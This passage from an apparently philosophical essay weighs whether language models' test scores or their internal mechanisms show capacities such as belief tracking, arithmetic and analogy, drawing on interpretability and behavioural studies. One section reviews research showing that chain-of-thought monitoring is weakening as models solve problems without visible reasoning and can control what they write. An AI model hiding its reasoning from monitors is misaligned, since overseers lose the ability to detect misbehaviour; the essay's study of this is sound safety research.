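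*Mechanist* (2026) adds evidence from smaller models. It describes an AI system that searches for mechanisms in other models and tests the ones it finds. In the Pythia models, the system found attention heads that contribute to answers about people's beliefs. As one of these models was trained, it got better at answering such questions, and switching those heads off had a correspondingly larger effect. The system also traced two kinds of mistake to competition between belief computations, the kind of interference that Millière and Rathkopf describe.

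All these belief studies used models with public weights. The largest, Llama-3.1-405B, is from 2024 and is much weaker than the frontier models of 2026. The newer models may use the same mechanism for false-belief stories, but a similar score is weak evidence that they do.

### What did the internals predict?

The most impressive predictions in these studies are about models that researchers had altered. No one would have guessed from Llama's scores that copying numbers from a story about tea would make it answer "beer". Zhong and colleagues similarly predicted that their Pizza network, if left with only one circle, would go wrong on pairs of numbers a particular distance apart, because its method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. With one circle, its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain distances. Successful predictions like these are strong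 evidence that an explanation is right.

But people who rely on a test score usually want to know how an unaltered model will answer new questions, and the studies predicted much less about this. Nanda and colleagues measured the general method taking shape thousands of passes before the test score rose, which would have been useful warning of a new ability. However, they learned which five waves to measure only after they had finished training the network, and they still couldn't predict when the score would jump.

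When GPT-J answers a sum with the wrong number, that number is exactly 10 too low 46% of the time and exactly 10 too high 28% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark ruled out failure to carry as the cause, because answers that were 10 too low were not more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. They then looked at the model's final ratings and found that the ratings of numbers 10 apart tend to rise and fall together, so the highest-rated wrong answers are often 10 away from the right one. This is a good explanation, but they found it after seeing the mistakes, and they ruled out failure to carry without using the internals.

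Nikankin and colleagues tried to explain why Llama3-8B gets some sums right and others wrong. Slightly more of the model's rules applied to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right, although the researchers had suspected the opposite. The rules favoured the right answer less strongly on the sums it got wrong, but the difference was small and would probably be a poor guide to which sums the model will get wrong.

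Sahin and colleagues' finding suggests that if a model uses the same attention heads for questions about outdated beliefs and outdated photographs, further training that damages those heads should make it worse at answering both. Someone who had seen only the model's false-belief scores would have no reason to test it on photographs.

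## How reliable is our knowledge of a model's process?

Researchers have worked out how small networks do clock arithmetic and how some language models answer questions about a few simple kinds of story. Under the mechanism requirement, we would need this kind of knowledge about every capacity we credit a model with, including broad ones like reasoning. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on whether anyone could get such knowledge.

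### Small parts of large systems

Freiesleben points out that most of the mechanisms found so far concern narrow matters, such as facts about Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, or addition. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes an especially careful investigation of this kind, in which Chris Olah and colleagues studied how InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, detects curves. They traced the ability to a group of neurons in its first five layers, with about 50,000 adjustable values. The earliest neurons respond to simple patterns of light and dark, which later neurons combine into lines and then curves. To check that the neurons were not just recognising particular curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial curves with different colours and fills, and the neurons responded in the same way.

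However, detecting curves is only an early step in recognising a dog, and someone who understood these neurons perfectly could not say how the network tells a husky from a wolf. The studies of belief tracking are limited in the same way. They explain how models answer questions about very simple stories, but leave out most of what people mean by theory of mind. Kästner and Crook hope that findings about one model will carry over to others, because systems that do a difficult task efficiently may arrive at similar solutions. That would save a lot of work, but understanding how other models detect curves would still leave the rest of dog recognition unexplained.

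### Information that nothing uses

A network can also contain information that plays no part in its answers. Kästner and Crook cite a 2024 evaluation, also by Freiesleben, of two popular methods for studying image networks. One generates an image that makes a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible, and the other matches neurons to things in labelled pictures. Freiesleben concluded that neither method is enough to show what a part of the network contributes to the whole.

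The usual remedy is to intervene on the network, but this can mislead too. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that the numbers experimenters copy into a network may activate a "dormant" pathway that the network does not normally use, so that unused information appears to be in use. Similarly, an engineer might connect a disconnected thermometer to a boiler valve that nobody ever turns, find that warming the thermometer now changes the heating, and wrongly conclude that the thermometer already controlled the boiler.

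Defenders of the method replied that an explanation found this way can still help people predict and control the network. That is a good answer for an engineer who wants to change what a model does, but it does not help someone who wants to know how the unaltered model got its score.

### Too many explanations

Even if researchers find the right parts of a network, several accounts of what those parts do may fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards for a good explanation leave only one candidate, a property called identifiability. They used networks small enough that they could search through the possible explanations. One network had six neurons between its two on-or-off inputs and its output. It computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which means answering yes only when exactly one input is on.

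A network can use different methods to work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on. It could check whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and answer yes if the first check is true and the second is false. Or it could check whether only the first input is on and whether only the second is, and answer yes if either check is true.

| Inputs | At least one on | Both on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Answer |
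|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | no | no | no | no | no |
| on, off | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| off, on | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| on, on | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The two methods always give the same answer, so we can tell them apart only by finding the intermediate steps inside the network. Méloux and colleagues looked for these steps in two ways, both modelled on how interpretability researchers study larger networks.

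The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still get every answer right when everything else is removed. They found 85. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, such as "both on". The average circuit had about 536 consistent readings, which makes more than 45,000 explanations for six neurons. A single neuron can have more than one reading. For example, a neuron might produce 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. It checks whether at least one input is on if we count 0.5 as a yes, or whether both are on if we count it as a no.

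They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that might carry out each one. The standard for a match was stricter here. Whenever they changed the numbers that supposedly represented an intermediate step, the network's answer had to change exactly as the algorithm implied. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

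The problem got worse in bigger networks. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of neurons per layer from two to five, the median number of explanations they found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. A language model is far bigger than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so it is hard to guess how many explanations would fit one. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not arise in language models, but they think someone needs to show why it wouldn't.

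How much this matters depends on what the remaining explanations have in common. We don't have to choose between the Clock and the Pizza to know that the little network can do its task. Similarly, if every explanation that fit a language model involved keeping Sam's belief separate from the contents of the bag, we could credit the model with doing so without knowing which explanation was right. But we would have a serious problem if some explanations described belief tracking and others described a shortcut.

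The second method for XOR is close to a lookup table, since it lists the two cases in which the answer is yes. A list and a rule hardly differ when there are only four possible questions, but they differ a lot when the questions are about stories, because a list fails on any story that is not on it. So if studies of a model's internals left us unsure whether it was using a list or a rule, we could often find out by asking it something new.

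### Does confirming a mechanism depend on behaviour?

Researchers nearly always test a proposed mechanism by looking at what the network does. Méloux and colleagues compared a circuit's answers with the whole network's, and an altered network's answers with an algorithm's predictions. Olah and colleagues built their own curve detector, setting its connection strengths by hand to match their explanation, and found that it responded to images very much as InceptionV1's did. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning that a wrong explanation would probably have failed it.

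This makes the strong mechanism requirement look circular. If we can learn nothing from a system's behaviour until we know the process behind it, and we confirm the process by observing behaviour, we can never get started. Researchers also use behaviour to decide where to look for a mechanism. Prakash and colleagues searched for a belief-tracking mechanism using stories on which the model had answered correctly, which would make little sense if correct answers were uninformative. A very small network is a partial exception, because a mathematician could work out its answers from its weights without running it, but nobody can do this for a language model.

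A defender of the requirement can reply that interventions on a model's internals test much more than ordinary questions do. Prakash and colleagues made a model give the wrong answer "beer" by copying in its internal numbers from another story. That answer had a much higher likelihood ratio than an ordinary right answer such as "coffee".

This is a good reply, but it implies that behaviour is evidence of process, and that some behaviour is just better evidence than other behaviour. Whether ordinary questions are good enough then depends on the questions. Pfungst's were good enough to show that Clever Hans could not add. Interventions do not always settle the matter either. The XOR network had 159 perfect matches, which could all pass because each was tested only by interventions on the numbers it gave a meaning to. To choose between two explanations, researchers need an experiment for which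 the explanations predict different results, which could be an intervention or a new question.

### How much detail is enough?

Kästner and Crook argue that where safety is at stake, we need to understand how a system's parts work together as a whole. Nobody can test every input, and they think we need this understanding to anticipate failures on inputs unlike any that were tested. Their example is CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook think ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to expect this. But researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and predict.

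The example doesn't quite support their conclusion. We only need to know about one kind of neuron to predict the mistake, not how the whole of CLIP works. Once someone suspects the mistake, they can confirm it with an apple and a sticky label. Looking inside CLIP is valuable here because it suggests a test people might not otherwise think of, and one of the main weaknesses of relying on behaviour is that we may not think of the right test.

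A better reason to want an account of the whole system is that a network can contain more than one process. For thousands of passes through its training data, the network Nanda and colleagues studied had both memorised answers and a general method. Finding a good mechanism in a model therefore doesn't show that it produces every answer, because a different process might take over when the questions change.

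An explanation can cover a whole system without describing it in detail. Interpretability researchers have produced some excellent detailed accounts of parts of models, but nobody has an account of the whole of any large language model, even one that leaves out the details. Kästner and Crook's argument requires an account of the whole. They don't expect anyone to explain each of the 175 billion adjustable values in GPT-3, and they accept that a fairly abstract description may sometimes be enough.

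An abstract description of a model's process can satisfy the mechanism requirement if it rules out the wrong processes that could have produced the score. "It predicts the next token" is too general because it does not distinguish one model from another. "It records what each character has seen and consults that record when asked what they believe" is detailed enough, even though it leaves out every neuron, because it excludes the shortcuts that Ullman was worried about. Sometimes a single fact is enough, as when Shieber used only the size of a machine's memory to rule out a lookup table.

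If a description as coarse as Pfungst's account of Clever Hans is enough, the requirement to know a model's process is much easier to meet. It is also closer to the behavioural view, because in practice it may amount to requiring better tests.

### Reading a model's working

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Reading it takes far less work than studying a network's internals. A chain of thought comes before the answer, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the one, which it gave when asked afterwards how it got its answer. Each time a model produces a token, it takes in everything it has written so far, so the written steps can be part of how it reaches its answer. If a model can solve a problem only when it writes out the steps, the steps probably help produce the answer. Researchers can check this by asking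 for the answer alone, or by changing a figure in the working to see whether the answer changes too.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading models' reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave. They warn that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and that developers could make the reasoning less informative by changing how they build models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) is encouraging, because a model that cannot easily control what it writes in its reasoning is less likely to be writing for show.

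In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that help people oversee models are weakening, some faster than expected. In particular, models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take at most about six minutes. Recent models are also better at controlling their written reasoning when told to, though the institute has no figures on how often they do this in ordinary use.

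In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues report that the better a model learns to predict text in pretraining, the first stage of training, the better it reasons without written steps. Some changes to a network's design also improve this ability. The forum writer draganover presents more evidence of the link with pretraining in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026). The link is not very surprising, because models that predict text better tend to be better at most things, but it makes the problem unlikely to be a quirk of one model. Wang and colleagues expect models' reasoning to become less revealing as the models get more capable.

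Written working is therefore good evidence of how a model reached its answer mainly for problems that the model cannot solve without it, and there are fewer of these every year. It is especially weak evidence for the tests that started this dispute. A false-belief story is a few sentences long, and a current model can probably answer a question about it without writing out any working. The model might write a sensible paragraph about what Sam has read and still have reached "chocolate" in some other way.

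### What can we ask for now?

Nobody can yet explain how a frontier language model reasons in general. If we could learn nothing from its test scores until someone did, we could learn nothing from its low scores either. Sceptics would then have to stop citing models' mistakes on questions about transparent bags, which few of them would want to do.

A more modest requirement would be that anyone who credits a model with a capacity because of its score should say which shortcuts might have produced the same score, and give evidence against them. When the capacity is narrow and researchers have access to the model's internals, some of that evidence can come from inside the model, and if a lot depends on the answer, it would be careless not to look for it. For a capacity as broad as reasoning, most of the evidence will have to come from behaviour for now. We should be less confident in claims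 that nobody has tested with varied and unfamiliar questions.

At present, looking inside a model is more likely to discredit a score than to vindicate it. Evidence that a model was using a stored answer key would be enough to disregard its score on that test. If researchers found a mechanism for tracking beliefs, they would still have to show that it produced most of the right answers and that it would work in stories unlike those they had studied.

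## Must a capacity work as it does in people?

A model may get its answers by a method unlike ours. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately. Someone who learned this might decide that the model was not really adding. Millière and Rathkopf call this kind of mistake mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method substantially different from the human one must lack generality, however well the model performs.

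Millière and Rathkopf argue that we should ask how general and flexible a model's method is, not how closely it resembles ours. A model that uses a general algorithm for addition can add, even if no person has ever added that way, and it might add better than we do. Looking sums up in a giant memorised table doesn't count as being able to add, because the table is useless for any sum that isn't in it.

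Many scientists who study animals already make a similar assumption. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* calls it the "cognition thesis", the idea that cognition can arise in systems with very different structures, and mentions research on octopuses, bees and even slime moulds, which have no neurons. The philosopher Michael Pelczar goes further in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, arguing that a machine can have an intelligent mind if its input-output architecture is comparable to a human brain's, whatever internal structure supports it. Unlike Pelczar, Millière and Rathkopf care what happens inside, since they rule out the table of sums.

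Millière and Rathkopf agree that researchers have to start from human abilities, but think they should use them as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. One could object that human thought is the natural yardstick, because people are our only undisputed example of thinking in language and models learned from what people wrote. But if we made neurons part of the definition of reasoning, a silicon machine could not reason, whatever experiments showed. Millière and Rathkopf therefore want to define capacities in terms of algorithms and leave out the physical details.

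This is a good reply to someone who insists that a capacity requires neurons. It doesn't answer someone who thinks having a capacity means using a particular algorithm, because a silicon machine could run that algorithm and an experiment could show whether it did.

### When the process is part of the capacity

Sight-reading is the ability to play music from a score without having practised it. A pianist who has just heard the piece and plays it by ear may produce the same notes, but she is not sight-reading, because the word refers partly to the method. "Adding" doesn't specify a method, so people who use their fingers, paper or an abacus are all adding.

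It is less clear whether "theory of mind" names an ability or a particular way of exercising it. Hu and colleagues point out that some researchers use the term for a specific computation, in which we work backwards from a person's actions to their mental states using a theory of how mental states cause actions. In that sense, a model that judged everyone's beliefs correctly by some other means would not have theory of mind. But if psychologists discovered that people don't use this computation, they would presumably conclude that theory of mind works differently than they had thought, not that people lack it. This suggests that the term, as ordinarily used, does not require a particular algorithm.

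Researchers who want to use a model to explain people do need to know whether its process matches ours, and the recent argument about Centaur is mainly over this question. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur by further training an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices well in many kinds of experiment. They presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition and reported that its internal activity had become more like that of human brains.

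*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* warns that readers may commit the "ascription fallacy", which is to assume that if a machine produces the same output as people, the theory that explains the output in people also explains it in the machine. The model Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, so its success at predicting them is unsurprising and is weak evidence of how it does so.

The paper supports this with an experiment that tested whether five other language models, without Centaur's special training, could predict 300 human choices in a two-stage decision task when given a description of how the task worked. The models fitted the choices about as well as Centaur reportedly did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. But the measurements were rather crude. The researchers estimated the probability a model assigned to each choice by asking it the same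 question 150 times, on a setting that makes a model nearly always repeat its most likely answer.

If the result holds up, a model does not need Centaur's training to match people on this task. That alone doesn't show that any of these models works differently from people, since they could all share a human-like process. The paper also argues that attention, memory and learning work differently in artificial networks and in brains. But these differences are mostly in the machinery, and two systems with different machinery can run the same algorithm. Centaur's predictions are poor evidence about whether its process is like ours.

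The paper also uses the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which one of its authors, Antonio Lieto, introduced in 2021 to judge how far an artificial system fits theories of how people think. With the weights the paper suggests, the overall mark simplifies to roughly

$$P \approx 0.5\,S + 0.25\,G + 0.25\,M.$$

$S$ is the share of a chosen psychological theory's mechanisms that the model implements, weighted by importance. $G$ is the range of things the model can do. $M$ measures how closely the model's accuracy, errors and response times match people's. The mark for accuracy is $1/(1+|\Delta|)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the model's accuracy and people's. If people get 80% of the questions right, a model that gets 100% right and one that gets 60% right both receive a mark of 0.83.

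Marking a machine down for being faster or more accurate than people makes sense if the aim is to explain people, who make mistakes. It would be an absurd way to find out whether a machine can do arithmetic, because a pocket calculator would lose marks. The paper itself compares today's AI systems to aeroplanes, which can fly but can't explain how birds fly, because they do it by quite different means.

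### Failures that a person would not make

A system that works differently from us may also have difficulty with different things. Millière and Rathkopf's second error, auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a model lacks a capacity whenever it fails a test of it. The failure may instead come from an auxiliary demand, something else the test requires, and a demand that people hardly notice can be a serious obstacle for a model.

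A model can also fail because it had too little opportunity to work out the answer, like a student who has to do in her head what she could easily do on paper. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model whose users can choose how many times it repeats some of its internal steps. It was asked to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, but had to get larger jars because the ___ "were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", which makes no sense, but after more it favoured "glow sticks".

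Even asking a question can be an auxiliary demand. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) compared two ways of testing whether a model can tell a grammatical sentence ("Rachelle had bought that chair") from an ungrammatical one ("Rachelle had bought that chairs"). In the first, they showed the model both sentences and asked which was more grammatical. In the second, they asked no question and checked which sentence the model assigned the higher probability.

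Hu and Frank tested 13 models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models generally did better when the researchers read off their probabilities than when they asked them directly, and some of the smaller models did hardly better than guessing when asked. The gap tended to shrink as models got larger. The models had learned only to continue text, without the further training that teaches a chatbot to answer questions, so their trouble with direct questions is not surprising. Developmental psychologists have a similar problem with infants, who look towards a named object months before they can say its name.

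Hu and Frank stress that reducing auxiliary demands is not the same as making a test easier. Using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test harder, but the test still measures arithmetic. Turning the sums into stories adds an auxiliary demand, because the test now requires reading as well.

What counts as auxiliary depends on what we want to know. We can ignore a model's answers to questions about grammar if we only want to know whether it follows English grammar, but not if we want it to mark essays. Models have become better at answering such questions since Hu and Frank's experiment. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported on tests by Gašper Beguš and colleagues in which one model analysed language much as a graduate student in linguistics would, though most of the models they tried could not.

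Comparisons with people can also be unfair because the people had more preparation. In the sentence "The doctors that the cyclist near the trees visits are old", the verb "visits" has to agree with "cyclist", although "doctors" and "trees" are plural. Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people on sentences like this in 2021 and language models in 2022. In the hardest condition, which has this pattern of nouns, the models did worse than chance. But the people had first practised on 40 examples and were told after every answer whether it was right, while the models saw only the beginning of each sentence.

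*Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures* (Lampinen, 2024) repeated the test with Chinchilla, a 2022 Google DeepMind model, but put two simpler sentences before each question, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." Chinchilla then made fewer errors than people in every condition. With eight sentences instead of two, its error rate was below 10% in every condition. A model a tenth of its size also did better than people.

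Two sentences can't have taught Chinchilla English grammar. The model had learned from jokes and hurried forum posts as well as from books, so the sentences probably just signalled that correct prose would follow. Lampinen compares testing a model without any context to shouting a question at a stranger in the street. He also re-examined the human results. When people first met the hardest sentences after their practice, they did not clearly beat chance, although there were only 55 of them. The comparison between people and models is still imperfect, because the people were looking for errors in Italian sentences and the models were choosing between English verbs.

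A defender of language models could make an excuse like this for any failure. Lampinen mentions the old complaint that nobody can refute a claim about hidden competence. We can test the excuse by removing the supposed obstacle without supplying the capacity, then seeing whether the system succeeds. Lampinen's two sentences did this well.

### The shuffled alphabet

The obstacle was less clear in a dispute about analogies. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 often matched or beat undergraduates at puzzles such as "If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* become?" Most people answer *i j k m*. Hodel and West suspected that GPT-3 was relying on familiar runs of letters, so in *Response* (2023) they shuffled the alphabet. The new order began *x y l k w b f z t n* and ended *p d i c s e*. If *b f z t* becomes *b f z n*, then *p d i c* should become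 *p d i s*, because *n* comes after *t* in this alphabet and *s* comes after *c*. GPT-3 did much worse than people on most puzzles of this kind.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger study in which they moved between two and twenty letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people got 75% right on average, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about as well however strange the alphabet was, but the models' scores fell sharply as it got stranger. On more complicated puzzles, people did badly too. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models often lack people's robustness at making analogies and may depend on similarity to their training data.

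Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new puzzles require a model to count out each letter's position in the new alphabet, and that models were notoriously poor at counting. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to find the letters' positions and then did about as well as people. Webb and colleagues accepted that people don't solve the puzzles this way, but thought the result showed that GPT-4's trouble was with counting, not analogies.

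Lewis and Mitchell answered that nobody needs to know that *c* is the 24th letter of an altered alphabet to see that *s* comes next. When they asked GPT-4 directly for the next letter in such an alphabet, it was always right, and it named the previous letter correctly at least 97% of the time. This is strong evidence that counting was not the main obstacle, at least when the puzzle involves only neighbouring letters.

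However, Webb and colleagues changed two things at once. They told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only its answer, whereas the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. The second version may have done better because it could work through the puzzle step by step. A model that can name the next letter when asked may still be unable to use it in a longer problem without writing out the steps. If so, Webb and colleagues were right that GPT-4's low score understated its ability, but wrong about the reason.

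All these models are now old. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave puzzles in a shuffled alphabet to five newer ones:

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99% | 97% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |

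In Webb and colleagues' experiment, people got 51.5% of the harder kind right, and four of the five models now do better. GPT-5.4 got 89% of the easier kind right when set to low effort, which fits the idea that models do better with more room to work through a puzzle. The puzzles have been public for years, and Long and colleagues don't say whether the models could run code, so these scores may not reflect only how well models reason by analogy. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from GPT-4's failures that language models could never do such puzzles. The newer scores don't settle whether GPT-4 already had the ability, because later models may have acquired something it lacked.

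### Abilities that usually go together

When a person can do one thing, we expect them to be able to do similar things. Webb and colleagues point out that there is no particular reason for abilities to go together in machines as they do in people. They make this point in defence of models, because it means a model that counts poorly may still reason well. But it also means we can infer less from a model's good score than from a person's about abilities the test didn't measure.

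Qwen3.8-27B got 63% of the harder alphabet puzzles right overall, but only 3% of those in which it had to replace a letter that was out of sequence. It did much better on average at the other five kinds of puzzle, which used the same alphabet. A person who could continue a sequence could probably spot an error in one fairly often. Anyone who knew only the model's overall score would have badly misjudged what it could do.

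Similar gaps can appear in theory of mind. Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Silico-centric Theory of Mind*, gave GPT-4-Turbo a test in which people have to explain why characters say things that aren't literally true, and it got nearly everything right. They then asked it whether an exact copy of itself would benefit from extra instructions before taking the same test, and told it to write some only if necessary. It wrote instructions in all 250 trials, usually about 3,000 characters long. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that it failed to understand what its copy already knew.

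This does not convincingly show a failure of theory of mind. Telling a model to think step by step often improves its answers, even though it adds no new information, so there is some reason to expect instructions to help a copy. The model may also have written them because it was trained to be helpful. Still, anyone who relied on its score to judge whether it could brief other AI agents efficiently would have been disappointed.

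If a model reaches its answers in an unfamiliar way, we may be right to credit it with a capacity but wrong to expect the abilities that usually come with that capacity in people. We can test those abilities separately and tell users where the model is weak. Such weaknesses are not a reason to deny that the model has the capacity, just as poor spelling is not a reason to deny that a brilliant mathematician can do mathematics.

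### Starting from what we can see

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think we should start from simple observations rather than from processes. One of their observations is that ChatGPT understands the question when we ask it for the capital of France. They then argue that understanding and answering questions involves much else, including beliefs and desires. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes them as concluding that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They also argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot help us discover a model's mental states, which is almost the opposite of the mechanism requirement.

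Cappelen and Dever describe a mistake they call the Performance–Existence Fallacy, which is to treat poor performance as evidence that a system lacks linguistic or cognitive capacities. They ask us to imagine aliens with perfect memories who conclude that humans have no minds because we can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago. This is a good argument against inferring from a few odd errors that a system has no mind. But poor performance can be excellent evidence that a system lacks a particular capacity. If a child gets every sum wrong in several well-designed tests, she probably can't add, though she obviously has a mind. Millière and Rathkopf are more careful and object only to assuming that failure always shows that the capacity is missing.

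An obvious objection to Cappelen and Dever's starting point is that it assumes what is in dispute, since a sceptic will agree that ChatGPT produced the word "Paris" but not that it understood the question. Cappelen and Dever make the same objection to sceptics who say that text prediction explains everything a model does. If "everything" includes understanding questions, these sceptics have admitted that the model understands them. If it does not, they have assumed that there is no understanding to explain.

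Cappelen and Dever have a point about those sceptics, but a sceptic can avoid the problem by saying only that the model produced "Paris", which both sides can accept, and asking what best explains it. Cappelen and Dever would then need a reason to think that when a machine seems to us to understand, it usually does. They say they are not functionalists, so they can't reply that understanding is just behaving in the right way. They have to treat our impression as evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often machines seem to understand when they don't. Even ELIZA seemed to some people to understand them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* also accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect a tendency to see them as human.

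Starting from an impression is not circular if we are prepared to give it up. The crowds in Berlin could reasonably start from the impression that Clever Hans was adding, as long as they were willing to let Pfungst's tests change their minds.

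## When is reliable performance enough?

The crowds who watched Clever Hans wanted to know whether he could add, but people who use a language model's score usually have more practical questions. They may want to know whether a particular answer is right, whether the model will do as well on similar tasks, whether it will work under unfamiliar conditions, or whether it will behave the same way when nobody is testing it. The answer to each question depends more on how the model works than the answer to the one before.

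### Checking the answer itself

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> = *c*<sup>n</sup> for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic published a version that a computer can check in full. Dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote it in 11 days, following a simplified form of Wiles's argument. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which the author must spell out every step. People occasionally suggested priorities, but Anthropic says they wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

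Nobody needs to know how the agents found these steps, because Lean checks each one against the rules of logic. If they are all valid, the theorem is true. Mathematicians treated Wiles in much the same way. When he first announced a proof, in 1993, his ability was a good reason to read it, but they still spent months checking it, and a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to repair.

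We do have to trust the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean appear to accept a bogus proof a few lines long. When a program looked up one character at an extremely distant position in a piece of text, Lean's logical definition returned an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could therefore "prove" that an empty text was not empty, and anything follows from a contradiction. The core program that checks proofs was not at fault, and the bogus proof was easy to detect because Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, and this list included an extra one about trusting the compiler.

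Anthropic's proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Another program confirmed that the proved theorem matches the statement in Lean's main library of mathematics, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement would be useless. People who rely on the proof therefore need to know a good deal about how Lean checks proofs, but not how Claude produced this one. They learn very little from one correct proof about whether Claude could prove another theorem.

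### A good record on similar tasks

Most answers don't come with a proof, and people often use a model because they don't want to do the checking themselves. They then need some other reason to expect the next answer to be right.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research problems from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The team arranged for each answer to be a number or set of numbers that would be hard to guess, and as far as the team knew, none of the answers was publicly available. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write its own programs, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Without the web, it got 46 right.

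Many of the problems were variations on published work. One was about how information leaves a black hole in four dimensions, and a paper had worked out a similar case in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the paper's five-dimensional formulas without adapting them and got the wrong answer. Astra adapted them correctly, so it was not just reproducing something it had read.

Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had got several more problems wrong. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were correct. This kind of check would not catch a mistake that Astra and an expert had both made.

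If Astra could solve only 90% of problems like these, it would get 49 or more out of 50 right only about 3% of the time. A physicist with a similar problem can therefore reasonably expect a correct answer without knowing how Astra will find it.

But her problem has to be similar to the ones in the test. Chandra and colleagues kept problems that models solved easily, because they wanted a representative collection, but they mostly invited experts they knew. Some of those experts had used AI to help solve their problems, so a few solutions may have leaked. Most importantly, all 50 problems were well-defined calculations. Before physicists can do such a calculation, someone has to choose a theory and a question worth asking, and Chandra and colleagues' impression is that current agents have poor taste in questions.

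Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend trust based on a good record in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They were writing about computer simulations, which go through far too many steps for anyone to follow. Their view, computational reliabilism, builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The believer does not need to know how the process works. Durán and Formanek describe four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

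- Its makers have checked that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results agree with measurements.
- The results stay much the same when they make small changes to the assumptions.
- Similar simulations have a history of success.
- Experts in the subject have judged that the simulation is sound.

Some of this evidence is harder to get for a language model. Researchers can compare its answers with known ones, as Chandra and colleagues did, but nobody wrote down equations for it to solve, so they can't check whether it solves them correctly. Its history may also be short, because developers often replace models.

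Goldman's critics also raised what they call the generality problem. We can describe the process behind any answer broadly or narrowly, and its reliability depends on the description. When Astra works out how two particles scatter, it is doing a well-defined physics calculation, which it does very reliably. It is also answering a difficult question, and its record on difficult questions in general may be much worse. It is sensible to expect similar results only on tasks like those in the test, but we can be wrong about which tasks are alike, as Qwen3.8-27B's uneven results on the shuffled-alphabet puzzles show.

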